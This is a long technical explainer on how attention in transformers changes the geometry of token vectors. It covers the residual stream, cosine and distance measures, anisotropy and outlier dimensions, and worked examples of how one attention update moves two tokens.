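# How attention changes the geometry of token representations in transformers

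## Token vectors, attention and the residual stream

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence, usually a text, as a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises them in a series of layers. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, at first for translation, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it. In each layer, a step called attention mixes the vectors, so the vector for one word takes in information from other words in the text. The vectors can be treated as points in space, and mixing changes the distances and angles between them. Researchers have studied these changes with mathematical models and measurements on trained networks, and much of that work concerns whether attention moves the vectors of related words closer together.

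A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in its fixed vocabulary has a learned vector called an embedding. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The information that distinguishes the two uses has to come from the surrounding tokens, through attention.

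At a given layer, the model holds a vector x_i for token i, a column of d numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick) works with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with d = 4,096. The vector is a point in a space with d axes, where distances and angles follow the same formulas as on a sheet of paper. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A larger result means a higher probability that this entry comes next, so the direction of a token vector directly affects the prediction.

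### One layer, step by step

Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several heads, which run in parallel and do the same calculation with different learned weights.

For token i, a head multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get the query, a vector with far fewer entries than x_i. It multiplies the vector x_j of every token, including i, by another learned matrix, W_K, to get the keys. Each query and key has d_h entries, commonly 64 or 128. The head takes the dot product of token i's query with each key and divides it by the square root of d_h. The resulting score, s_ij, is high when the query and key are long and point in the same direction.

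A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1 for each token i:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores changes the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the scale of the scores controls how sharply attention concentrates. Theorists express that sharpness as a single number, the inverse temperature β. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) places β in front of the dot product inside the exponential, where a trained model has 1/√d_h. At β = 0 every token gets equal weight, and as β grows the highest-scoring token gets nearly all of it.

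The weights determine how much token i draws from each token, and two further matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information it receives. W_V maps each x_j to a shorter value vector of d_h numbers, the head sums the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and W_O maps the sum back to d numbers. Because the weights are scalars, applying the matrices before or after the summing gives the same result, so they combine into one d-by-d matrix, the value-output map M = W_O W_V. Many papers call it the OV circuit, and call the combination of W_Q and W_K the QK circuit.

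The model then adds the head's result to the vector it already had:

x_i → x_i + Σ_j a_ij M x_j

That is the attention update for one head, leaving normalisation aside. (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same step with rows in place of columns, as much of the literature does, so the matrices appear there in the opposite order.)

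If M were the identity matrix, each attended token would pass on a scaled copy of its own vector, and the update would turn x_i toward a weighted average of the vectors in the text. But a trained M can rotate x_j, shrink it, reverse it, or pass on one feature and drop the rest. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat W_Q and W_K, which determine which tokens a head draws from, as separable from M, which determines what it draws. Training adjusts the two parts separately. A large attention weight between two tokens does not determine which way either vector will move.

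The formula is linear in the token vectors when the attention weights are fixed. But the weights also depend on the vectors and sum to 1, so changing one attended token changes the contributions of all the others.

### Many heads, each with a narrow reach

A full attention layer adds up the results of its heads, each with its own weights and its own M. Code usually concatenates the head results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent. Treating heads as separate terms in a sum simplifies the mathematics, but a head need not be the natural unit of what a model has learned. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into parts with distinct functions. In the attention layers, these parts typically span several heads.

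Each head's result passes through a vector of only d_h numbers, so the output of W_O lies in a subspace of at most d_h dimensions. With d = 4,096 and d_h = 128, that is about 3 per cent of the dimensions. The same bottleneck limits what the head can pick up. Molina (2023) points out in *Traveling Words* that M maps at least d − d_h independent directions to zero, so any part of x_j that lies along them has no effect on the result. If two tokens' vectors differ mostly outside a head's output subspace, that head can do little to change the difference.

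In practice the subspaces of a layer's heads overlap, although in the standard design their sizes add up to d, enough to cover the whole space. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with effective rank, a smooth count of how many directions a set of vectors uses. Across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, the output of a whole attention layer had an effective rank of around 60 per cent of d, against around 90 per cent for feed-forward outputs and for the token vectors themselves. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they deleted the attention output and then restored it direction by direction, strongest first. The top 39.1 per cent of directions recovered over 99 per cent of the lost prediction quality, whereas the same recovery for the token vectors took 96.9 per cent. They traced most of the narrowing to the output matrix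 W_O.

### The feed-forward part and the causal mask

After attention comes the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP. It multiplies the updated x_i by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to x_i. It does this for every token separately, using the same weights. Tokens with identical vectors therefore stay identical, but different vectors can move closer together or further apart. A model repeats the attention and feed-forward steps many times. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 layers in Kimi K3, a very large open model that Moonshot released in July 2026.

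Models that generate text, such as GPT, also need a causal mask. They learn to predict each next token, which would be trivial if a token could draw on the ones after it. The mask sets a_ij to zero whenever j comes after i, and softmax distributes the weight among the tokens up to and including i. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. Models such as BERT, which analyse a complete text, have no causal mask. Rigollet and many other theorists study the unmasked case because it is more symmetrical, though Rigollet notes that masked attention behaves in closely related ways.

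### Position and normalisation

Only the mask in the update formula depends on word order. Earlier GPT models added a learned position vector to each embedding before the first layer, so two copies of the same word started at different points. Most later models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* prints code for one such model, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position and leaves values unchanged. Position then affects the weights a_ij but does not enter M x_j directly, and two copies of a word start at the same point. Kimi K3 uses no explicit position information, but the causal mask still provides some information about order because each token has a different set of predecessors.

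Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, which puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d; a learned rescaling and shift usually follow. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. What matters more for geometry is where the step sits:

Post-LN: x → LN(x + Attention(x))

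Pre-LN: x → x + Attention(LN(x))

The 2017 transformer used Post-LN, in which each layer rescales the whole running total. GPT-2 and most models since have used Pre-LN, in which each layer takes in a normalised copy and the total itself is not rescaled. Among the hybrids, according to Raschka, OLMo 2 normalises a layer's output just before adding it, and Gemma 3 normalises both before and after the attention step. In a Pre-LN model, M acts on the normalised copy of x_j, so the update formula above is exact only up to that rescaling. The placement of normalisation also affects how quickly token vectors collapse onto one another in deep models.

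### The residual stream as a sum

Each attention and feed-forward layer in a Pre-LN transformer adds its output to x_i, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting embedding and all attention and feed-forward outputs so far. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues named this sum the residual stream and described it as a shared communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Adding a layer's output to its input goes back to the LSTMs and highway networks of Jürgen Schmidhuber's group and to residual networks for images. The 2021 paper's contribution was to analyse transformers in terms of this sum, and its vocabulary has become standard in the field.

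If layer 3 adds a vector u to the residual stream, u is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds −u. An attention head can cancel u in this way when token i attends only to itself and M maps u to −u. Elhage and colleagues reported "hints" that some parts of trained models do this, including heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose M has large negative eigenvalues. They added that such heads might delete information only under certain conditions.

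An early contribution stays in the vector but can fade. Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in a Pre-LN model the length of the vector grows roughly in proportion to depth. Each layer normalises its input, so as the vector grows, any one earlier addition makes up a smaller share of what the layer receives.

Some of the largest open models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum. The V4 models run several copies of the stream in parallel and mix them at each layer with a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1 (DeepSeek, 2026). Kimi K3 uses the scheme from the *Attention Residuals* report, in which a layer's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs (or of blocks of them), with weights from a softmax over depth. A layer in such a model can ignore an earlier output that no layer has subtracted, and a later layer can use it again. For these models, x_i plus an update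 is an approximation, but attention within each layer still mixes tokens through weights and value-output maps.

### One example

Take the text "the river bank flooded", with one token per word, and a head in which "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.8. Leave out the small contributions from "the" and from "bank" itself, and the update is

x_bank → x_bank + 0.8 M x_river

Queries and keys only produce the high weight of 0.8, and neither enters the residual stream. The vector for "bank" moves by 0.8 M x_river, so whether it moves closer to "river" depends on M. If M roughly preserves the direction of x_river, "bank" turns toward "river". If M sends x_river to another direction, such as one that marks land as opposed to finance, "bank" takes on the relevant fact about its neighbour but may be no closer to it, or may be further away. Molina writes that the query-key map "brings related terms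 closer together", which is a fair description of the comparison of queries with keys but not necessarily of the vectors in the stream.

Whether attention from "bank" to "river" moves their vectors together can depend on which "river" vector is used and how closeness is measured. The causal mask prevents "river" from attending to "bank", but the vector for "river" still changes in the same layer through its attention to "the" and to itself, so "bank" can be compared with either the old vector or the new one. The straight-line distance between two vectors can also shrink while the angle between them widens.

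## What it means for two tokens to be related, and to be close

In "the river bank flooded", "bank" and "river" are related in the sense that a head gives the pair a high attention weight. But when people claim that attention brings related tokens together, they often mean tokens that have similar meanings, are the same word in two contexts, or are likely to be followed by the same token. A pair can be related in one of these ways but not the others, so the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

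### Four senses of "related"

"River" and "stream" have similar meanings whatever text they appear in. Researchers usually judge this kind of similarity by human ratings. Datasets such as SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 list pairs of words with similarity ratings from several people, and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared those ratings with vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers. To get one vector per word, they averaged its vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Averaging removes much of what attention did in any one sentence, so the result describes words in general.

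An attention weight relates two positions in one text within one head, and it need not reflect what the tokens there mean. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention in many heads regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text, and sometimes a full stop or a newline. In those heads, the first token is strongly related, by attention weight, to almost every token after it.

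The same word can also occur in two different texts, such as "dog" in a sentence about running and in one about bacon. Attention doesn't pass between separate texts, so it can move each "dog" vector only through the words around it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of a word's occurrences and called the result self-similarity. After a correction for how similar all vectors are, self-similarity in BERT and GPT-2 was lower in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few meanings but appear in many contexts, had some of the lowest values.

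Finally, two tokens can be related through what comes next. "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in" end in different words, but "Paris" is likely after both. The final vectors of both prompts have to lead to the same prediction, so they need something in common by the last layer. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave five open models multiple-choice questions and collected the last token's vector from each prompt. In the middle-to-late layers, the vectors regrouped by answer letter, mostly within a single layer. Questions with the same answer letter ended up close together even if they were otherwise unrelated. For Qwen3-8B on school science questions, the match between the groups found by a clustering algorithm and the correct letters rose from 0.16 at layer 23 to 0.88 at layer 24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

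So late layers can separate two uses of "dog" and bring together the ends of two unrelated questions, and these findings are consistent.

### Distance and angle for a pair

Euclidean distance is the length of the difference x_i − x_j. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors and depends only on the angle:

cos(x_i, x_j) = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of x. One formula connects the two measures:

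‖x_i − x_j‖² = ‖x_i‖² + ‖x_j‖² − 2 ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ cos(x_i, x_j)

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(x_i, x_j), so cosine and distance determine each other. For vectors of other lengths, the two measures can rank pairs in opposite orders. The vectors (8, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 4, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and a distance of about 1.4. The second pair is closer, but the first has the higher cosine.

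One reason to prefer cosine in Pre-LN models is that each layer normalises its input, so its calculation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. But cosine is hard to interpret near 1. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, 0.99 is about 8 degrees, and 0.9999 is less than 1 degree. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and about 0.99 for averaged BERT vectors. These two values would look the same on most plots, but the angles differ by a factor of ten.

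Each head has its own version of closeness, because its W_Q, W_K and W_V each reduce a token vector to d_h numbers. Suppose that a head's keys depend only on the second entry of a two-entry vector. Then (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have the same key, although their cosine similarity is −0.98. Leaving position aside, every token that can attend to both will give them equal weight in that head. The two may still pass on different information, because that depends on W_V. Closeness in one head can therefore be measured by the distance between W_K x_i and W_K x_j, or between W_V x_i and W_V x_j.

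The attention score itself compares the query of one token with the key of another, so it is not symmetric and is not a distance between token vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of two heads. In one, ordinary tokens' queries lay nearer to the sink tokens' keys than to other keys. In the other, the two sets of keys were about equally far away. (They used t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional points on a page, which distorts distances, so the plots are an illustration more than a measurement.)

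### Measures for a whole sequence

A sequence of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and researchers usually summarize how similar the pairs are with one number per layer. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) describes three such measures, which earlier papers had used more or less interchangeably to test whether a transformer makes its tokens too similar.

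The strictest is a ratio. Take the average of all the token vectors, measure how far the tokens deviate from it, and divide by the size of the average. The ratio reaches 0 only when all the vectors are the same relative to their length. (The literature, borrowing from signal processing, calls the two parts the high-frequency and low-frequency components.)

The next is the mean pairwise cosine:

(2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} cos(x_i, x_j)

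It reaches 1 when all tokens point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The loosest is effective rank, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed in 2007. Stack the token vectors into a matrix with one row per token and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how far the tokens extend along each of the matrix's main directions. Then

p_k = σ_k / Σ_m σ_m

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

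If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. It falls to 1 when all token vectors lie on one line through the origin.

Dovonon and colleagues point out that each test is looser than the one before it. If the ratio goes to 0, the mean cosine and the effective rank both go to 1, but the reverse does not hold. Two vectors in the same direction with lengths 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1 and a ratio of 0.5. Two opposite vectors have an effective rank of 1 and a cosine of −1, so a report of "rank collapse" does not by itself show that tokens became alike.

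*Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, also measures the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The values below are for five arrangements of ten tokens. The ratio uses the root-mean-square deviation.

| Ten tokens | Mean pairwise cosine | Pairs above 0.9 | Effective rank | Deviation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at right angles, length 1 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 3.0 |
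| The same, plus a shared offset of length 3 | 0.90 | 0% | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| Two tight clusters of five, at right angles | 0.44 | 44% | 2 | 1.0 |
| One line, five tokens pointing each way | −0.11 | 44% | 1 | undefined |
| All identical | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, each token vector is 3c + e_i, where c is a unit vector common to all tokens and the e_i are unit vectors at right angles to c and to one another. Any two token vectors have a dot product of 3² = 9, and each has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so every cosine is 0.9 even though the e_i have nothing in common. No pair is strictly above 0.9, but every pair would be if the coefficient of c were 3.1.

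In the two-cluster row, each cluster contains 10 pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs are within a cluster. The LessWrong post gives this share as 0 because it counts only pairs across the two clusters. The share is the same in the next row, where the two groups point in opposite directions. Only the cosine and the rank distinguish the two rows.

Effective rank also has two versions. Some researchers square the singular values before normalising them, which gives more weight to the strongest directions. For the shared-offset row, squaring lowers the effective rank from 5.8, which would suggest that the tokens use more than half of the available directions, to 1.65, which would suggest that they have nearly collapsed. Values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

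### Dimension, clusters and change between layers

Effective rank counts straight directions. A curve that winds through fifty directions has a high effective rank, but a position on it takes only one number to specify, so its intrinsic dimension is one. The common estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, takes the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour and to its second-nearest, and computes the ratio of the second distance to the first. If points fill d dimensions evenly at a small scale, the share of points with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, an eighth of the points in three dimensions, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d.

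Such estimates can be very low. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, pooled last-token vectors from all layers of Llama models and got 2.98, although each vector has thousands of entries. Coskun and colleagues caution that TwoNN scales poorly to high-dimensional data and that its estimates can vary a lot. At the layer where their models' vectors regrouped by answer, intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over all directions, dropped sharply.

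These two studies applied the measures to one vector per prompt, so each point represented a prompt. A low dimension among these points does not mean that the tokens within one text lie close together.

The LessWrong post finds groups of tokens with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. It labels isolated tokens as noise and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It complements the share of pairs above 0.9 well, since ten tokens with a shared offset are all equally far apart and have no dense regions. The post allows clusters of two tokens, so its counts include single close pairs.

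Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers. For each layer, subtract the average token vector and fill a table with the dot products of every pair of tokens. If the tables are K and L,

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 when the second layer has only rotated or uniformly rescaled the tokens. It says nothing about whether tokens are close, only whether the pattern of closeness has changed.

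CKA is misleading for collapsed layers. If all tokens are identical within each of two layers, CKA without centring is 1 even if the layers collapsed onto unrelated directions, because each table holds a single repeated value. With centring, both tables are all zeros and CKA is 0/0, which is undefined. If the layers have almost collapsed, centred CKA compares only the small differences that remain. The LessWrong post therefore leaves out CKA for layers with an effective rank below 2. CKA is also misleading when one token is very far from the others. If the first token in both layers is hundreds of times as far from the rest as they are from one another, it accounts for nearly all of both tables, and CKA is near 1 however much the other tokens have moved.

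Kapil and Upla (2026) note in *TGO-II*, a study of a vision transformer, that two layers with the same spread of variance can occupy entirely different subspaces, so they used CKA in addition to the spectrum.

### When every pair looks similar

In most trained models, unrelated tokens have a cosine well above 0. Their vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath described it in 2018 for word embeddings that do not depend on context. They found that all the words shared a large average vector and a few strong directions, which reflected word frequency more than meaning. Ethayarajh showed that contextual vectors are anisotropic too, using the mean cosine between randomly chosen words as the measure. In GPT-2, this mean was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

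Current models vary widely in how evenly their token embeddings are spread across directions. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) gives the mean cosine between vocabulary embeddings for a range of text-embedding models, including 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and 0.85 for KaLM-v1.5. A cosine of 0.8 would be high in the first model and below average in the second. Among the six large language models compared in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic.

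One remedy is to subtract a baseline from every similarity, as Ethayarajh did with the mean cosine of random pairs in each layer. If random words have a mean cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's occurrences are further apart than two random words typically are. The baseline has to come from the same layer because it can change abruptly between layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that random words in Llama models became much more similar in the second layer and then less so. We could therefore learn little about a sentence from a similar jump among its words.

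The baseline should also use the same formula as the measure. Ethayarajh's measure for words in one sentence is the cosine of each word with the sentence average, but the baseline is the cosine between pairs of words. Ten tokens at right angles to each other have a cosine of 0.32 with their average and 0 with each other, so unrelated words can appear related.

Another remedy is to subtract an average vector before computing cosines. An average over many unrelated texts, taken separately for each layer, removes what all tokens share and leaves what the tokens of one text share. Subtracting the sequence's own average would instead remove the effect being measured if attention had pulled the whole sequence toward a common direction. It would also make the mean pairwise cosine nearly useless, because the shared-offset tokens and the two clusters in the table above would both score −0.11, as would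 any ten vectors with equal lengths after centring.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel regard it as an artefact of a few extreme dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work by Nathan Godey and colleagues suggesting that attention may produce it, and argues that syntax favours concentration in a few directions. If attention does produce anisotropy, centring discards part of what attention does to the geometry. It is safest to report similarities both before and after centring, since a result that appears only in the raw cosines could come from a shift common to all text.

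### A few dimensions can decide the answer

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate each dimension's contribution. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for at least 99 per cent of the mean cosine. That dimension's average value in the last layer was 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to 0.

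A dimension with a large but constant value raises every cosine without changing which pairs look most similar. A dimension that varies a lot is worse, because it determines the ranking. One study tested for this by deleting the dimensions that contributed most to the cosines and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, deleting one dimension left 767 that explained only 2.8 per cent of the variation in the original cosines. In the last layer of GPT-2, the remaining dimensions explained 82 per cent after one deletion and 23 per cent after three. The study reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

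The dimensions that dominated the cosines were often unimportant to the model. Setting them to zero in the last layer of XLNet or GPT-2 barely changed the predictions. Cosine matched behaviour better in BERT, though still imperfectly. A raw cosine in these models can therefore mainly reflect one to five dimensions that barely affect the output.

They compared several corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human ratings of word pairs:

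- Standardising worked best. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no dimension has a larger scale than another.
- Subtracting only the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme dimensions vary too much.
- Removing the strongest common directions, as Mu and Viswanath had proposed, usually helped, but the result depended on how many they removed.
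- Replacing each entry by its rank within the vector improved every layer of every model, though often by less than the other methods. It needs no statistics from other texts.

After these corrections, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies had concluded that word meaning fades in late layers, but much of that apparent fading came from the measure.

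The models in that experiment are old and small, and human ratings test only the "similar meaning" sense of relatedness. But the warning still applies. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) lists narrow cones and rogue dimensions among the known problems, and analyses how token positions in a prompt vary together instead of comparing raw vectors. Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt's punctuation or format shift the cosine between residual vectors.

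### Very large values on the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme distortion. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry of any token vector was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were this extreme, always in the same two dimensions and on the first token or the first full stop or newline. The paper roughly defines a massive activation as an entry above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. Massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions above, which are large for many tokens. None of the 10 outlier dimensions the paper identified in LLaMA2-7B held a massive activation, so deleting those dimensions does not remove the massive activations.

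Newer models also have these spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position and found that 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of items developed the spike in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. An early feed-forward layer creates it, the residual stream carries it through the middle of the model, and a late layer cancels it. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's norm ratio reached 310 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

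A few entries account for nearly all of the vector's length, so any two tokens that have the spike have a cosine close to 1, whatever words they are. Timkey and van Schijndel had found a milder form of this. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. If a study counts the first token and a full stop as related tokens that attention brought together, they may be close only because both have the spike.

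The effect on sequence measures can be just as large. One long token can make an uncollapsed sequence appear to have collapsed. If the first token has length 300 and the other 99 have length 1, all at right angles, the effective rank is 5.5, or 1.01 if the singular values are squared first. It would be 100 if the lengths were equal.

The simplest fix is to leave the first token and any delimiter that carries a spike out of the measurement. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the rank also works. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that the effective depth of Gemma 3 12B was 17 per cent above a reference value before correction, and 27 to 35 per cent below it after each of four similar corrections.

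The correction should be applied to the stored measurements and not to the model, which needs these entries. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B while it was running, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Replacing them with their usual values had no noticeable effect, so they act as constants. Some architectures need little correction. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest entry of 17,536 in a baseline model and 378 in one with gated attention, in which learned gates can scale down what attention adds.

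### Vectors that lengthen with depth

The growth in vector length that makes early additions fade also distorts distances. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the vectors grow because updates partly point in the direction the stream already has. In a 2023 post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT-2 XL from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. In some of the models that Heimersheim and Turner tested, however, the length decreased over part of the depth.

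If two vectors grow fivefold and keep the same angle, the distance between them also grows fivefold. So if vectors grow with depth, a plot of raw distances against depth would show tokens moving apart even when their directions had not changed. Dividing each distance by the typical vector length in its layer, or rescaling every vector to length 1, removes this effect. Rescaling to length 1 also discards differences in length between tokens, but the next layer's normalisation discards most of those anyway.

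The order of the corrections matters. With the same 100 tokens as before, the first token alone contributes a vector of length 3 to the average. If we subtract that average before dropping the first token, the other 99 all shift by the same vector of length 3, and the cosines between them rise from 0 to 0.9.

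## What one attention update does to the distance between two tokens

Take any two tokens i and j in the same text. A head adds Σ_k a_ik M x_k to the first vector and Σ_k a_jk M x_k to the second. Subtracting one new vector from the other gives

x_i' − x_j' = (x_i − x_j) + M Σ_k (a_ik − a_jk) x_k

The new gap between the vectors of tokens i and j is the old gap plus a correction. The correction is M applied to a weighted sum of all the token vectors, where the weight on each token k is the attention i gives it minus the attention j gives it. If i and j both give "river" a weight of 0.3, for example, "river" drops out of the correction, whatever M does to its vector.

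Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the differences a_ik − a_jk sum to 0. The positive differences add up to t, the share of attention that the two tokens distribute differently. The sum of the token vectors weighted by all the differences equals t times the difference between two weighted averages, one over the tokens that i attends to more than j does and one over the tokens that j attends to more than i does. These averages can't be further apart than the two most distant tokens in the text. So if i and j distribute only 5 per cent of their attention differently, the correction is at most 5 per cent of the largest distance between tokens, times the most that M can stretch a vector.

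For the distance to fall, the correction has to point back across the gap without overshooting. With D for the old gap and u for the correction,

‖D + u‖² = ‖D‖² + 2 D·u + ‖u‖²

so D·u must be negative and large enough to outweigh the last term. A correction of −D would put both tokens on the same point, and a correction of −3D would leave them twice as far apart as before, with their positions swapped.

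This formula doesn't determine the cosine between the two tokens. Any part of the update that both tokens receive equally cancels out of their difference, but it can still change the direction of both vectors. Two tokens that attend identically therefore stay exactly the same distance apart, while the angle between them can change substantially.

### Two tokens that attend to each other

Let x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1). Their distance is about 1.41 and their cosine similarity is 0. Each token attends to itself with weight 0.6 and to the other with weight 0.4. Softmax produces these weights when a token's score for itself is about 0.41 higher than its score for the other.

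If M is the identity, the new vectors are

x_1' = (1, 0) + 0.6 (1, 0) + 0.4 (0, 1) = (1.6, 0.4)

x_2' = (0, 1) + 0.4 (1, 0) + 0.6 (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.6)

The distance rises from 1.41 to 1.70 and the cosine from 0 to 0.47, so the tokens are further apart but point in more similar directions. If M is minus the identity, the new vectors are (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4). The distance falls to 1.13 and the cosine to −1, so the tokens are closer together but point in opposite directions.

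The reason is easier to see in the sum and the difference of the two vectors. For M = αI (the identity times a number α), one update does this:

x_1' + x_2' = (1 + α)(x_1 + x_2)

x_1' − x_2' = (1 + 0.2α)(x_1 − x_2)

Suppose each token gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, and the update adds α times the weighted average to each token. The sum of the two vectors is then multiplied by 1 + α, because each token's weights add up to 1, and their difference is multiplied by 1 + 0.2α, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The distance between the tokens is the length of the difference. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is (‖sum‖² − ‖difference‖²) / (‖sum‖² + ‖difference‖²), so it depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. A positive α lengthens both the sum and the difference but lengthens the sum by a larger factor, so the distance and the cosine both increase.

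| α | Sum grows by | Difference grows by | New distance | New cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.98 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.70 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.27 | −0.53 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The update in the last row brings the tokens closer by both measures, but only by moving them to the other side of the origin, to (−0.2, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.2).

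The factor of 0.2 would be negative if each token attended more to the other than to itself. With weights of 0.3 to self and 0.7 to the other, and M the identity, the distance falls to 0.85 and the cosine rises to 0.83. A head can't produce those weights here by taking dot products of the token vectors themselves, because (1, 0) has a larger dot product with itself than with (0, 1). It needs query and key matrices that give each token a higher score for the other than for itself.

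The same restriction holds for longer texts. If a head scores tokens by plain dot products, M is a positive multiple of the identity, and two tokens attend over the same set of tokens, then one update never shortens the distance between them. The softmax average is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the convex function log Σ_k exp(β x·x_k) at the token's position x. The difference between a convex function's gradients at two points never points against the gap between those points, so D·u can't be negative. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, use this argument for an idealised attention that runs continuously, without normalisation or feed-forward layers. They prove that distances never decrease under one condition on the value and query-key matrices and never increase under the opposite condition,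 using a distance that depends on those matrices.

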